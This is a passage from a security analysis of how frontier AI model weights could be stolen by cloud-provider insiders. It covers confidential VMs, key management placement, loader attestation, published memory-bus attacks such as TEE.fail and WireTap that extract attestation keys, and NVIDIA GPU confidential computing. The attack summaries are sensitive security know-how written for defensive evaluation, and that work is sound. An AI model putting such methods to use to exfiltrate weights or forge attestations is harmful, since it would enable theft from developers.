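Google and Microsoft offer confidential virtual machines. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* says these are meant to work much like any other virtual machine while keeping data confidential from the operator. Each is a TEE, so the barrier to administrators is a technical limit like Nitro's, but it comes from the processor maker, usually Intel or AMD, rather than the cloud provider. The customer therefore relies less on the provider's word. However, the customer has to choose a confidential machine to get this protection.

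Customers can also have someone other than the provider check the attestation. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a product in which Cohere, an AI developer, runs models in confidential machines and uses an Intel service to check the attestation. Google has connected an Intel service of this kind to Confidential Space, its product for running attested programs on sensitive data.

According to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), an Azure customer who wants protection from Microsoft itself must also either be able to inspect the virtual machine's code or bring its own virtualisation software and a trusted operating system. Otherwise, the hardware could be protecting a program that passes data to Microsoft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the products of Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide only some of the guarantees that a confidential system needs.

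Google has commissioned several reviews from NCC Group. Gazdag (2022), in *Public Report*, found no vulnerabilities in the parts of Confidential Space that the firm examined. The firm reviewed a 2025 version mainly by testing the running system, which provides stronger evidence than interviews (NCC Group, *Public Report*). Visinescu, in *Public Report*, reviewed an encrypted disk service whose keys are allowed to exist in readable form in only two places, both inside protected hardware.

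*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative audit on insiders acting under orders from management. Ten NCC consultants spent 100 person-days on a Google system that answers requests from people's phones using Google's own models, running on its TPUs. They reviewed the architecture and some of the source code, and the most notable problems they reported were minor. Google wanted to stop a rogue administrator from accessing users' data, even by abusing hypervisor-level access on any number of servers. The consultants concluded that users would have a high level of protection from malicious insiders, unless Google "as a whole organization" decided to expose the data.

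Anderson and colleagues explain that the exception exists because Google controls Borg Prime, the central system its servers rely on to confirm that other servers are running genuine software. Google could make Borg Prime confirm an altered server as genuine, and that server could send copies of the data elsewhere. More fundamentally, any company that designs and builds the hardware can add a hidden way to extract the data, because the chip has to work on readable data. Anderson and colleagues knew of no commercially reasonable precaution that Google had failed to take, and thought the company could not avoid keeping this power.

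The audit covered users' data and Google's own models. It did not assess what happens to another developer's weights on TPUs rented from Google, and it excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform that the system also uses. But the argument about hardware applies just as well to weights, and it also applies to Amazon, which designs the Nitro cards and the Trainium accelerators.

The same consultants wrote that Borg Prime, the key store and the TPU hardware each have their own procedures to prevent any single insider from compromising them. To get the data, a Google executive would still need the cooperation of people who run at least one of these.

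### A loader that both sides can inspect

Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, and Anthropic designed their 2025 system for a developer and a provider that do not trust each other. Its KMS releases the key only to a loader that has passed attestation. But attestation proves only which program is running, so an approved loader that secretly copied the weights out would still pass.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want both companies to be able to read the loader's source code, either by owning it jointly or by publishing it. This does the developer little harm, because the loader is a general tool that can run many models. It must not contain secrets of its own, and it should use the weights only as needed to run the model.

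If the provider builds the program, the developer cannot rule out an added function for revealing weights by reading the source code, because the finished program might not match it. The best-known remedy is a reproducible build, in which each company builds the program from the same code and they compare the results. They could also analyse the finished program directly, or use a version that an independent party has built and checked.

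Even then, the provider runs everything around the loader. It starts the loader and carries all its messages, including those to the KMS, so the loader has to verify who it is communicating with. When someone finds a flaw in a version of the loader, the developer must revoke that version's access to the key, or an attacker could run it again and use it to decrypt the weights.

NVIDIA, which makes many of the accelerators, divides trust in a similar way. Under its *Trust & Threat Model*, the machines' operator keeps the service running but should never see keys, readable weights or decrypted memory. NVIDIA says this does not protect against physical attacks, side channels (indirect clues, such as timing) or a compromised administrator of the key-release system, which together cover much of what a determined provider could attempt.

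The version that Anthropic described building for itself in 2025 gave less protection against the provider than the full design. It put the loader in a separate virtual machine, which the hypervisor isolated from the rest of Anthropic's software. The loader accepted only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which ensured that several engineers had reviewed the code. This defends well against a hacker who breaks into Anthropic's other software or a rogue Anthropic employee, but less well against the company that controls the hypervisor. Anthropic may have strengthened the design since.

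### Where the key is kept

If the provider hosts the KMS, its staff may not need to attack the TEE. The provider holds the encrypted weights in its storage and the key in its KMS, so someone who controlled both could decrypt the weights without access to a server that runs the model. This is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider "essentially has access" to a KMS that it hosts. The developer then has no assurance that the provider cannot read the weights, however good the TEE is.

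The warning is about the company and does not mean that any employee can use the KMS at will. According to AWS, Amazon also offers customers specialised hardware modules for their keys, certified to a US government standard. RAND's experts judged most attackers unlikely to defeat tamper-resistant devices of this general kind. However, a module that never releases its key will still decrypt data for anyone whose request it accepts. If the provider's software decides which requests to accept, whoever controls that software can get data decrypted without breaking the module. The Nitro review does not address this risk, because none of its seven claims is about the KMS.

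Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the key. The last column of this table partly extends their argument.

| Where the key is kept | Main advantage | Main difficulty | What a hostile provider could still try |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own KMS, in the developer's account | Most convenient, and may already work with the provider's TEEs | The developer has to trust the provider and keep its own account there secure | Bypassing the policy and decrypting the stored file |
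| A KMS on a machine that belongs to the developer | The provider cannot edit the policy | The developer has to build a secure KMS, check attestations correctly and protect traffic over an outside network | Forging an attestation to get the key |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the protected area | Hard to engineer, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage | Attacking the TEE, or the chips that hold readable weights |

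The developer could also rent the machine that runs its KMS from a second cloud provider. That provider would have access to the key but not to the encrypted file, so the two companies would have to collude or one would have to steal from the other.

A developer that keeps the key outside the provider's control must still trust the maker of the hardware that signs attestations. On Nitro that is Amazon, which could in principle sign a false one. On a confidential virtual machine with an Intel or AMD processor, the provider would have to obtain a signing key or find a flaw in another company's chip to forge one. A developer may therefore gain little unless it chooses both the hardware and the key's location well.

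Wherever the key is kept, the developer can take two simpler precautions, logging every decryption and keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to load the weights. Both would make an unexpected request easier to notice, as long as the cloud provider doesn't control the logs or when the KMS is online. Anthropic acknowledged that the decision about which machines to trust "ultimately rests on the keyserver", and said it was exploring having other parties run independent keyservers.

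### One weight file, step by step

Suppose a developer encrypts a one-terabyte weight file on its own machines and runs the model on Nitro servers. The developer has inspected the loader and keeps the key in Amazon's KMS because that is most convenient. This example is hypothetical and does not describe how Anthropic hosts Claude.

| Stage | Whom the design stops | Whom it may not stop | Whose word this rests on |
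|---|---|---|---|
| The encrypted file sits in storage | Technicians who take a drive, and administrators who copy the file | Anyone who can also use the key | The developer's, which encrypted the file |
| The server starts | Technicians or administrators who have altered the firmware | People who can get altered software signed | Amazon's; NCC accepted the design but did not examine the cards |
| The loader passes attestation | Administrators who substitute a different program | Anyone who can forge the signature | Amazon's for the signature, the developer's for the loader |
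| The KMS releases the key | Staff without permission under the policy | Those who run the KMS and could bypass the policy | Amazon's |
| The processor holds readable weights | Administrators, who have no login and no command that reads memory | A technician who can attack the hardware | Amazon's, backed by its contract and by NCC's review of the design |
| The accelerators hold readable weights | Administrators using Amazon's management commands | A technician, depending on the chip | Amazon's and the chip maker's |
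| A drive reaches the end of its life | Technicians, who would find only encrypted data | Anyone who can also use the key | The developer's for the encryption, Amazon's for the disposal |

If Nitro works as Amazon describes it, an administrator acting alone has no obvious way to get readable weights at any of these stages. This supports Karnofsky's guess about people who can merely log in to the same machines. A technician can get only encrypted data from the drives, and would have to attack the memory or the chips to get readable data.

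The developer depends most on Amazon when the key is released, because a bypass there would make the later protections irrelevant. If the developer moved the key to its own KMS, it could enforce the policy itself, but it would still have to trust Amazon's attestation. If it also moved the model to confidential machines with Intel or AMD processors, it would rely on the processor's maker both for the attestation and to protect the processor's memory. It would still have to trust the provider with the building and the chip maker with the accelerators.

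The table lists no executives, who would have to act through the people in the third column. An executive would need developers and reviewers to cooperate to get altered software signed, and hardware specialists to attack a running server. Bypassing the policy on a provider-hosted KMS would require neither a modified hypervisor nor hardware skills, but the executive would still have to get past whatever internal checks the provider has on that service. For a developer that keeps its key there, those checks may matter more than the server's resistance to physical attack.

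## Laboratory attacks by people who can touch the server

A developer that withholds its key from the cloud provider relies on the processor's TEE to stop the provider's staff from reading the weights. That protection fails if the staff can read the TEE's memory or forge the attestation that a KMS requires before it releases the key. Since late 2024, academics have done both on Intel and AMD server processors, mostly using cheap parts and physical access to the machine.

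The attacks targeted Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which each protect a whole virtual machine. All three encrypt data that leaves the processor for the memory modules, the small circuit boards that plug in beside it. The encryption key stays in the processor, so someone who taps the wires in between sees only scrambled data.

### How scrambled data gives secrets away

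The weakness is that the same data at the same memory address is scrambled into the same result every time until the key changes. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls this a major root cause of the two best-known attacks.

Suppose a program keeps storing either "yes" or "no" at one address. An observer on the wires cannot decrypt the data, but sees one pattern for each answer. Once the observer learns from a single known case which pattern means "yes", they can read every later answer. Intel (2025) describes the researchers' method similarly, as building a dictionary that translates scrambled data into readable data.

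A dictionary works only for data with few possible values, so it would be a poor way to read a model's weights. The processor scrambles memory in 16-byte blocks. Each block would hold at least eight weights, and the same combination of weights would rarely appear twice at one address. Cryptographic keys are more exposed because calculations with them can use a small set of values repeatedly.

The scrambling also doesn't check that data is fresh, so if someone puts an old scrambled value back where it came from, the processor accepts it as current. Some of the attacks exploit this through aliasing, which makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Software that isn't allowed to use the protected address can then reach its contents through the other one.

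Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, did not have these problems. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) says that chipmakers gave up the stronger protection when they moved TEEs to servers, so that they could encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

### The attacks

Researchers from KU Leuven in Belgium and the universities of Lübeck and Birmingham disclosed the BadRAM attack in late 2024. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) describes an aliasing attack on SEV-SNP, the AMD technology meant to lock out the cloud provider. CyberInsider reported that the researchers could bypass SEV-SNP's attestation and alter a protected virtual machine without detection by changing a memory module's configuration. AMD responded with firmware that checks the memory for aliases when the server starts.

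Battering RAM, from some of the same researchers, gets past that check because the alias appears only after the check has run. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and the memory and does nothing until the attacker switches it on. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace, and names data centre maintenance staff among the people who could carry it out. Someone could also install the interposer while the memory is being made or shipped, according to SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*.

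In the WireTap attack, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted the key that an Intel server uses to prove its attestations genuine, just by watching the traffic to and from memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and the team had the key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

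Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. A few weeks later, TEE.fail, by much the same team as WireTap, demonstrated an attack on DDR5, which current servers use. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose official status was fully trusted and up to date, and could then sign false attestations for both SGX and TDX.

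The team extracted less from AMD's processors. The latest ones hide even the scrambled data from the hypervisor, but someone tapping the memory wires can still see it, and the team extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine. They did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. AMD handles that key in a separate secure processor on the chip, whereas Intel's key passes through main memory.

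All four attacks need some control of the server's software as well as physical access. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* describes a privileged attacker with access to the motherboard. TEE.fail also required modifying the operating system.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe an attack that needs no physical access. They took over the secure processor on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips and extracted the root secret from which it derives its attestation keys. They needed full administrative control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which remote management tools can provide. An attacker with the root secret can forge an attestation for any firmware version, including versions that fix the flaw. An administrator could in principle carry out the attack alone, but a developer can avoid the problem by refusing to release keys to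 chips of that generation.

| Attack and team | Tested on | Access needed | Cost of parts | What the team obtained | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024): Leuven, Lübeck, Birmingham | AMD SEV-SNP | Memory modules and host software | About $10 | A way to bypass attestation and alter a protected machine | AMD's firmware update blocks it |
| Battering RAM (2025): Leuven, Birmingham, Durham | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Brief access to the motherboard, and host software | Under €50 | Any data in SGX-protected memory; a way past AMD's attestation | Not shown on DDR5 |
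| WireTap (2025): Georgia Tech, Purdue | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Memory modules and host software | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key | Not shown on DDR5 |
| TEE.fail (2025): Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Memory modules and the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key; other keys from protected memory on both makes | No AMD attestation key; watches only a small part of memory at a time |
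| Shen and Qin (2026): Chinese Academy of Sciences and its university | First-generation AMD SEV-SNP | Host software and firmware | None | Root secret behind AMD's attestation keys | Later generations not tested |

Two other results are less directly relevant. *TDXRay* (2026) describes a software attack on Intel TDX by a malicious cloud operator, and its team warned Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others that rely on confidential computing to keep users' requests private. *DisARMed* (Henes, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) extended aliasing to Arm-based processors and showed that an ordinary program could use it without control of the operating system. The attack was on TrustZone, an older Arm technology, and not on the kind of TEE that protects a virtual machine in the cloud.

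### Why the attestation key is the main prize

Copying a whole frontier model off the memory wires would be difficult because its weights would be spread across many memory channels, the parallel paths between processor and memory. The TEE.fail device monitors only one channel, and an Intel server with DDR5 needs at least 16 channels to run SGX or TDX.

An attestation key is tiny compared with a model's weights. Flashbots, a company that runs blockchain services inside TEEs, argues in its article *Mind the Gap* that physical attacks do not depend on copying large amounts of data, since a small number of secret bits is enough to undermine the whole security model.

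Someone with a stolen attestation key could sign a valid-looking attestation for a program running without protection. If the key management service (KMS) accepted it, that program would receive the decryption key. The thief could then decrypt the weights file from the provider's storage and get the whole model without reading any weights from protected memory.

A stolen key also allows the theft to happen away from the guarded building. Attestation shows what software a server is running but not where the server is, so a server in somebody's basement can produce an attestation that looks the same as one from a data centre. A provider's employee who could reach the stored file and the KMS might therefore never have to open a server at work.

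An attacker would still have to include the approved loader's fingerprints in the forged attestation and get the request through to the KMS. A developer that logs requests to its own KMS may notice one that doesn't correspond to a server starting up. A key stolen from an Intel machine also couldn't be used to forge attestations on Amazon's Nitro, because Amazon signs those itself. None of the experiments above tested Nitro.

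Chuang and colleagues showed that better protection for the attestation key would not be enough. They attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose servers share one master key inside SGX. They extracted a server's own private key from protected memory and used it to get the master key, without forging an attestation. A weight loader also holds a key that unlocks all the weights, although it may need the key for only a short time. Nobody has published an attack of this kind on a loader.

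### From the laboratory to a data centre

None of these experiments involved copying a frontier model from a working data centre. The researchers worked undisturbed on servers they controlled. They mostly took keys, which are billions of times smaller than a frontier model's weights. They also attacked the main processor and its memory, while a running model's weights are mostly held in the accelerators.

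Any of these attacks would fit the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest category of attacker, although earlier work had put the cost of this kind of equipment at around $170,000. The low prices can understate the difficulty, because specialists in hardware security developed the attacks. Chuang and colleagues say that computer hobbyists could build their device. But before the researchers could use it, they had to work out how Intel's processors arrange data across the memory modules, which Intel had not published. A later attacker would have an easier time because the Battering RAM and TEE.fail teams have both published their interposer designs.

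Fitting an interposer normally requires taking the server out of service. The developer might notice, but servers break down often and technicians routinely replace their memory, so one missing server would cause little alarm. The Battering RAM interposer can stay in place, inactive, after the server returns to service. The TEE.fail equipment would presumably be harder to leave in a rack unnoticed, because it includes a logic analyser, a laboratory instrument that records electrical signals.

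The need for two kinds of access is a more serious obstacle for a lone insider. To repeat TEE.fail on one of the provider's own machines, a technician and an administrator would probably have to work together. In Habryka's scenario this obstacle mostly disappears, because an executive can assign both to the same job.

In RAND's comparison, a server processor with a TEE now looks closer to an ordinary computer than to a tamper-resistant smartcard. This supports Habryka's view of what his espionage team could do to the main processor, but the team would still have to use a stolen key to copy the weights.

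### One company in two roles

Intel and AMD both replied that their products do not promise to stop these attacks. Intel said that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It cited a 2021 document in which it had already said this, and declined to register the attacks as a vulnerability. After the researchers moved on to DDR5, Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD accepts that the researchers compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data, but says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

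The security writer Bruce Schneier objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against" ("secure enclave" is another name for a TEE). In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he describes the purpose of a TEE as separating the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it, so that the cloud provider cannot see what the customer is computing. A reader, Rob Stubbs, replied under the post that a processor can hardly protect a whole system against every physical threat, and that such protection would require the anti-tamper mechanisms found in dedicated hardware for cryptographic keys.

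Intel is right that it did not change its promise after the fact. But a customer who has heard that a TEE keeps out the cloud provider could easily miss the exception for physical attacks, and that exception matters most when the provider is the suspected thief.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that SEV-SNP is designed to protect customers against whoever runs the hypervisor, but relies on whoever houses the running machine not to attack the hardware. In today's clouds these are usually the same company, so a customer who doesn't trust Google or Microsoft to run the software must still trust it not to attack the hardware. Asad and colleagues think the recent attacks confirm that AMD was right to leave physical attacks out of the threat model.

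The division makes sense against a hacker who has taken over the provider's software, or an administrator working remotely, since neither can touch the machine. It also makes sense if the provider as a company is honest and guards its buildings well. It makes much less sense against an executive who commands both the administrators and the technicians, because that executive could order the technicians to tamper with the machine.

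### Proving where the machine is

Most remedies proposed since 2025 are meant to show that a server is in a reputable data centre. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026), the paper behind Flashbots' article, calls this Proof of Cloud, meaning a cryptographic proof that the hardware behind an attestation is in a facility run by a known provider.

Flashbots compares two ways for a customer to check that a machine belongs to the cloud provider. In Intel's, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, the provider signs a statement that it owns the machine, and the customer matches the machine's identity against the one in the attestation. Flashbots' own version, Data Center Execution Assurance, also uses a TPM, the kind of key-guarding chip that Nitro servers use when they start. On machines rented whole, it can check that nobody has altered the hypervisor. According to Flashbots, Google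 already offers something simpler, a public registry where anyone can look up whether an Intel machine is one of Google's.

These checks would stop a provider's employee from using a key extracted from a privately owned server to get the weights, because that server would not be on the provider's list. Checking the hypervisor could also expose a rogue administrator who had altered it.

Lists of approved machines do little against the provider itself, which writes them. If its staff took an attestation key from one of its own servers, the forged attestations would carry the identity of a machine on the list. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a colluding data centre operator could also remove an approved machine from the building and keep using it elsewhere until its approval expired or someone updated the inventory.

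*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) treats the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", on the grounds that a provider would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own machines. That is probably true for most customers' data, but less certain for the weights of a frontier model, which can be worth billions of dollars. A provider that sells competing models is also not disinterested.

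A registry run by outsiders depends less on the provider's word. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that use TEEs, records which machines are in which buildings, and several members must check each entry through audits, site visits and attestations, according to zkVerify (2025), one of its partners. Sakurai adds that registering a machine can involve tamper-evident radio tags and that new entries need a majority vote. This could make it harder to move a server out of the building in secret, but the registry's entries would all stay correct if a technician attacked the server where it stands.

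Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, is cheaper and more general. An organisation issues a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages, and the customer checks that the identifier in the attestation matches. It works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs, adds about five milliseconds to a check on Intel machines, and lets the organisation withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chipmaker. But Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, which is the case that matters here.

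TEE Anchor could help a developer indirectly. Any organisation can issue the certificates, so a developer could certify servers in a building it guards itself and refuse to release keys to any other servers. The protection would then come from the developer, instead of the cloud provider, controlling who can enter the building, and the developer would lose access to most of the computing power it rents.

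### Changing the encryption

Of these remedies, only better memory encryption would still work if the data centre's operator were the attacker. Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors already offer an integrity mode that checks whether anyone has tampered with data in memory. Intel says this gives additional protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. It probably would not stop TEE.fail, which extracts keys by reading memory traffic and does not need to change it.

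To stop an observer, the processor would have to scramble the same data differently each time it wrote it. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot make this change to existing processors through an update. They expect attacks on the memory wires to remain practical for the foreseeable future, and call for more research into encryption that is strong and fast enough for a server's memory. Sakurai thinks waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026, and notes that Intel dropped the stronger design for personal computers partly because it was slow.

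The TEE.fail team suggests a software stopgap, according to a description quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's post. Software would store a changing counter next to each piece of sensitive data so that the encrypted result never repeats. The counter takes up as much room as the data, so this would be reasonable for a key of a few dozen bytes but would double the memory needed for a model's weights. A developer could use this method in its own loader, but only Intel could apply it to the software that handles Intel's attestation keys.

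Even a complete fix would protect only the wires between processor and memory. Asad and colleagues also list voltage glitching (disturbing a chip's power supply to make it malfunction) and opening the chip's package to reach the circuits inside. A large cloud provider could afford the equipment for either attack.

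## How well the AI chips themselves are protected

When a model is deployed, its weights pass through the CPU's memory and then stay in the accelerators' memory until the model shuts down. On the most powerful GPUs this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips sealed into the same package as the GPU. The GPU reads the weights for every token it produces and never changes them, so a thief who can read the memory has plenty of time to copy them.

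An administrator of the host machine can freely read the memory of a GPU that runs without confidential computing, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. A host that no administrator can log in to, such as Amazon's Nitro, should prevent this. On other hosts, the developer depends on the provider's rules about who may become an administrator.

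### Copying weights from an unprotected GPU

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) say in *CloakLM* that most models run without confidential computing today. They attribute this to the slowdown it causes, about 10 to 20 per cent, but cite no survey of company practice. They say the weights could be visible to someone who controls another computer on the same infrastructure, another customer whose GPU shares the same high-speed links, and anyone who can touch the hardware.

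In the Hermes attack, a device on the connection between processor and GPU recorded enough traffic to rebuild a neural network exactly. In another attack, TunnelS, a modified GPU driver copied the GPU's memory while the model kept running. Both attacks produce raw data with no labels, but the usual software makes that data easier to interpret because it stores weights in large unbroken blocks and loads a model's layers in order.

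Jain and colleagues repeated the memory-copying attack on NVIDIA's L40S, a smaller GPU with 46 gigabytes of memory. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of weights, or 16 layers of a Llama model, in about eight hours. They assumed the attacker knew the model's architecture and had one correct answer to check the result against. Copying 48 gigabytes took about 45 seconds, so they presumably spent most of the eight hours putting the pieces in order.

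Their defence, CloakLM, makes that second job harder. It loads the layers in random order, scatters the weights around the GPU's memory in small pieces, and fills the connection to the processor with dummy traffic. This cut the share of weights in unbroken blocks from over 90 per cent to under 3 per cent. The same attack could no longer rebuild even 64 megabytes in the time available, and the models ran no slower.

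This would do little to stop a cloud provider. Jain and colleagues assume that the host's operating system, hypervisor and firmware are trustworthy, and accept that someone who can read the map of where the pieces are can undo the shuffling. The dummy traffic raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes to over eight minutes, which an insider could easily spare. The copy would still contain all the weights, and a better sorting method might succeed where this one failed. The evidence on tapping the connection is also limited, because Jain and colleagues simulated the tap and tested it on a small classifier instead of a language model.

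### How NVIDIA extends the TEE to the GPU

A stronger defence is to put the GPU inside the TEE. This is awkward because a confidential virtual machine's hardware blocks every outside device from its memory, including the GPU. NVIDIA first offered a solution with its Hopper generation of chips (the H100 and H200) and developed it further in Blackwell (the B200 and B300). It works like this:

1. The host switches on confidential mode and resets the GPU. The GPU wipes its memory and puts up a hardware firewall, which stops the host from reading the protected part of that memory and most of the chip's control settings.
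2. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. They derive a set of encryption keys from it.
3. The GPU produces an attestation, signed with a key that it derives from a secret NVIDIA burned into the chip at the factory. The virtual machine, or an NVIDIA service, compares the GPU's firmware and settings with approved values.
4. If everything matches, the developer can release the key to the weights.
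5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU, and leaves them in a part of memory that the GPU can reach. The GPU collects them and decrypts them into its protected memory.

The host can also turn confidential mode off. But NVIDIA says a change takes effect only after a reset, when the GPU wipes its memory, and attestation lets the customer check the GPU's configuration before using it. An administrator who leaves the protection off should therefore get no weights, as long as the developer releases its key only if the GPU passes that check.

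Someone who taps the connection between processor and GPU should learn little about the weights. The encryption changes with every message, so the same data looks different each time, and the receiver rejects old messages that are resent. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, add that the GPU disables a common debugging port in this mode. It also stops the server's management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to control the machine remotely, from accessing customers' data.

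NVIDIA's stated goals also include preventing data leaks through taps on the processor's memory, but that protection depends on Intel and AMD. Gu and colleagues point out that breaking into the confidential virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection too, because the driver and its keys are there. The TEE.fail team could forge processor attestations for Intel's TDX, and such a forgery might therefore give an attacker the weights without attacking the GPU.

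### From Hopper to Blackwell

Hopper's confidential mode originally worked with only one GPU per virtual machine. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for a frontier model. NVIDIA later added a mode that protects eight Hopper GPUs together, but it encrypts only the traffic between the processor and the GPUs. To improve performance, NVIDIA did not encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs.

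Each GPU normally keeps its slice of the weights in its own memory, so a technician who tapped NVLink on such a server would mostly see intermediate results. This gap is therefore less serious for weights than for users' data. However, Gu and colleagues warn that someone with access to this connection might be able to tamper with the data as well as read it.

Blackwell also encrypts NVLink traffic, for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. Eight B200s together have almost 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, enough for a one-terabyte model but barely enough for Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes, because the GPUs also need room for the conversations they are processing. A developer would have to spread a larger model over several servers. Jain and colleagues note that NVIDIA's protection does not cover the network between servers, so the developer would have to encrypt that traffic separately.

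NVIDIA's next generation of hardware should remove this limit for most models. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, which puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one protected group.

In principle, Blackwell can also exchange data directly with a confidential virtual machine instead of going through shared memory, if the processor and software also support it. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's driver still used shared memory on both generations in early 2026.

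### Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted

Recent papers seem to disagree about whether the weights are encrypted while they are in GPU memory. Jain and colleagues write that NVIDIA's protection controls who may read the memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, so someone who probed the hardware or got past the firmware could still recover them. Asad and Grunseid write in their benchmark of Blackwell that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory.

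For Hopper chips, Jain and colleagues are right that the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is not encrypted. NVIDIA confirms this in its description of the H100, explaining that it considers memory inside the chip package secure against everyday physical attack tools.

The evidence on Blackwell is less direct. Jain and colleagues include Blackwell in their claim, but they cite Gu and colleagues, who tested only the H100. Asad and Grunseid's own list of what Blackwell encrypts includes the connection to the processor, the commands sent over it and the links between GPUs, but not the memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe NVLink encryption as new in Blackwell and do not mention encrypted HBM. They refer once to keys for "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but this may mean the keys for data moving between the two. Blackwell's memory therefore probably also holds the weights unencrypted, and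 Asad and Grunseid seem to have used "encrypted" loosely for memory that the host cannot reach.

Reading the memory physically would still be hard. Gu and colleagues explain that someone would have to open the chip's package and probe the tiny connections inside, with a high chance of destroying the chip. NVIDIA does not promise to stop such "sophisticated physical attacks", but neither Gu and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues report that anyone has read a GPU's HBM this way. The thief would have to keep the chip running throughout, because HBM loses its contents without power, and succeed with every slice of the model. This is much harder than tapping a processor's memory modules. Exploiting a flaw in the GPU's firmware would be more convenient.

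| Where someone tries to read | Protection off | Hopper, protection on | Blackwell, protection on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection between processor and GPU | Readable | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Links between GPUs | Readable | Readable in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted |
| GPU memory, using the host's software | Readable | Blocked | Blocked |
| GPU memory, by opening the package | Readable, but very hard to reach | Readable, but very hard to reach | Probably the same as Hopper |

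### What outsiders have been able to check

NVIDIA publishes only general descriptions of how its protection works and keeps much of the software secret, so Gu and colleagues had to infer how the system works. They modified the parts of NVIDIA's driver that are open to inspection, recorded the driver's communication with an H100, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents and talks.

To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues acted as a hostile host and tried to read about four million positions in the GPU's control settings. With the firewall off, about 8 per cent returned real values. With it on, only 1,042 did, or 0.02 per cent. The firewall clearly blocks most reads, but NVIDIA has not published what most of the still-readable settings do, so the researchers could not tell whether any of them is dangerous.

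They also examined six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. The driver's commands were encrypted, but information about the command queue was not. A hostile host could follow what the GPU was doing, and might be able to repeat, omit or reorder commands. The time that large transfers took could reveal their size. When the GPU wiped part of its memory, the host could tamper with the signal that the wipe had finished. The researchers reported all this to NVIDIA, but none of it gave them a model's weights.

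The weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. Gu and colleagues could not inspect the relevant parts of CUDA, so they marked the security of this route as unknown. They saw CUDA fetch encryption keys, however, and inferred that it must use them for large transfers such as weights.

Asad and Grunseid's benchmark supports this. While they moved 8.25 gibibytes of data out of a Blackwell GPU, they recorded decryption operations covering 8.44 gibibytes, so the data seems to have crossed the connection in encrypted form. They were measuring speed and did not try to break in, but their result is better evidence than a diagram from NVIDIA.

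NVIDIA keeps much of the system secret, including most of the firmware inside the GPU and the exact order in which its security processors start, so developers have to rely on NVIDIA's claims about these parts. The secrecy also makes attacks harder, although a cloud provider that buys many GPUs may know more about them than the public does.

The software that manages the virtual machines creates a different weakness. Many companies use Kubernetes, a system for starting and supervising programs across many servers. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary command to enter a confidential virtual machine and read sensitive data there. The hardware does not prevent this because it treats the administrator as a legitimate user. If the cloud provider's staff run Kubernetes for the developer, they could have this access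 without attacking anything. The paper proposes giving the key only to the approved program, after a separate attestation, and disabling the tools that copy the program's memory.

### What the protection costs

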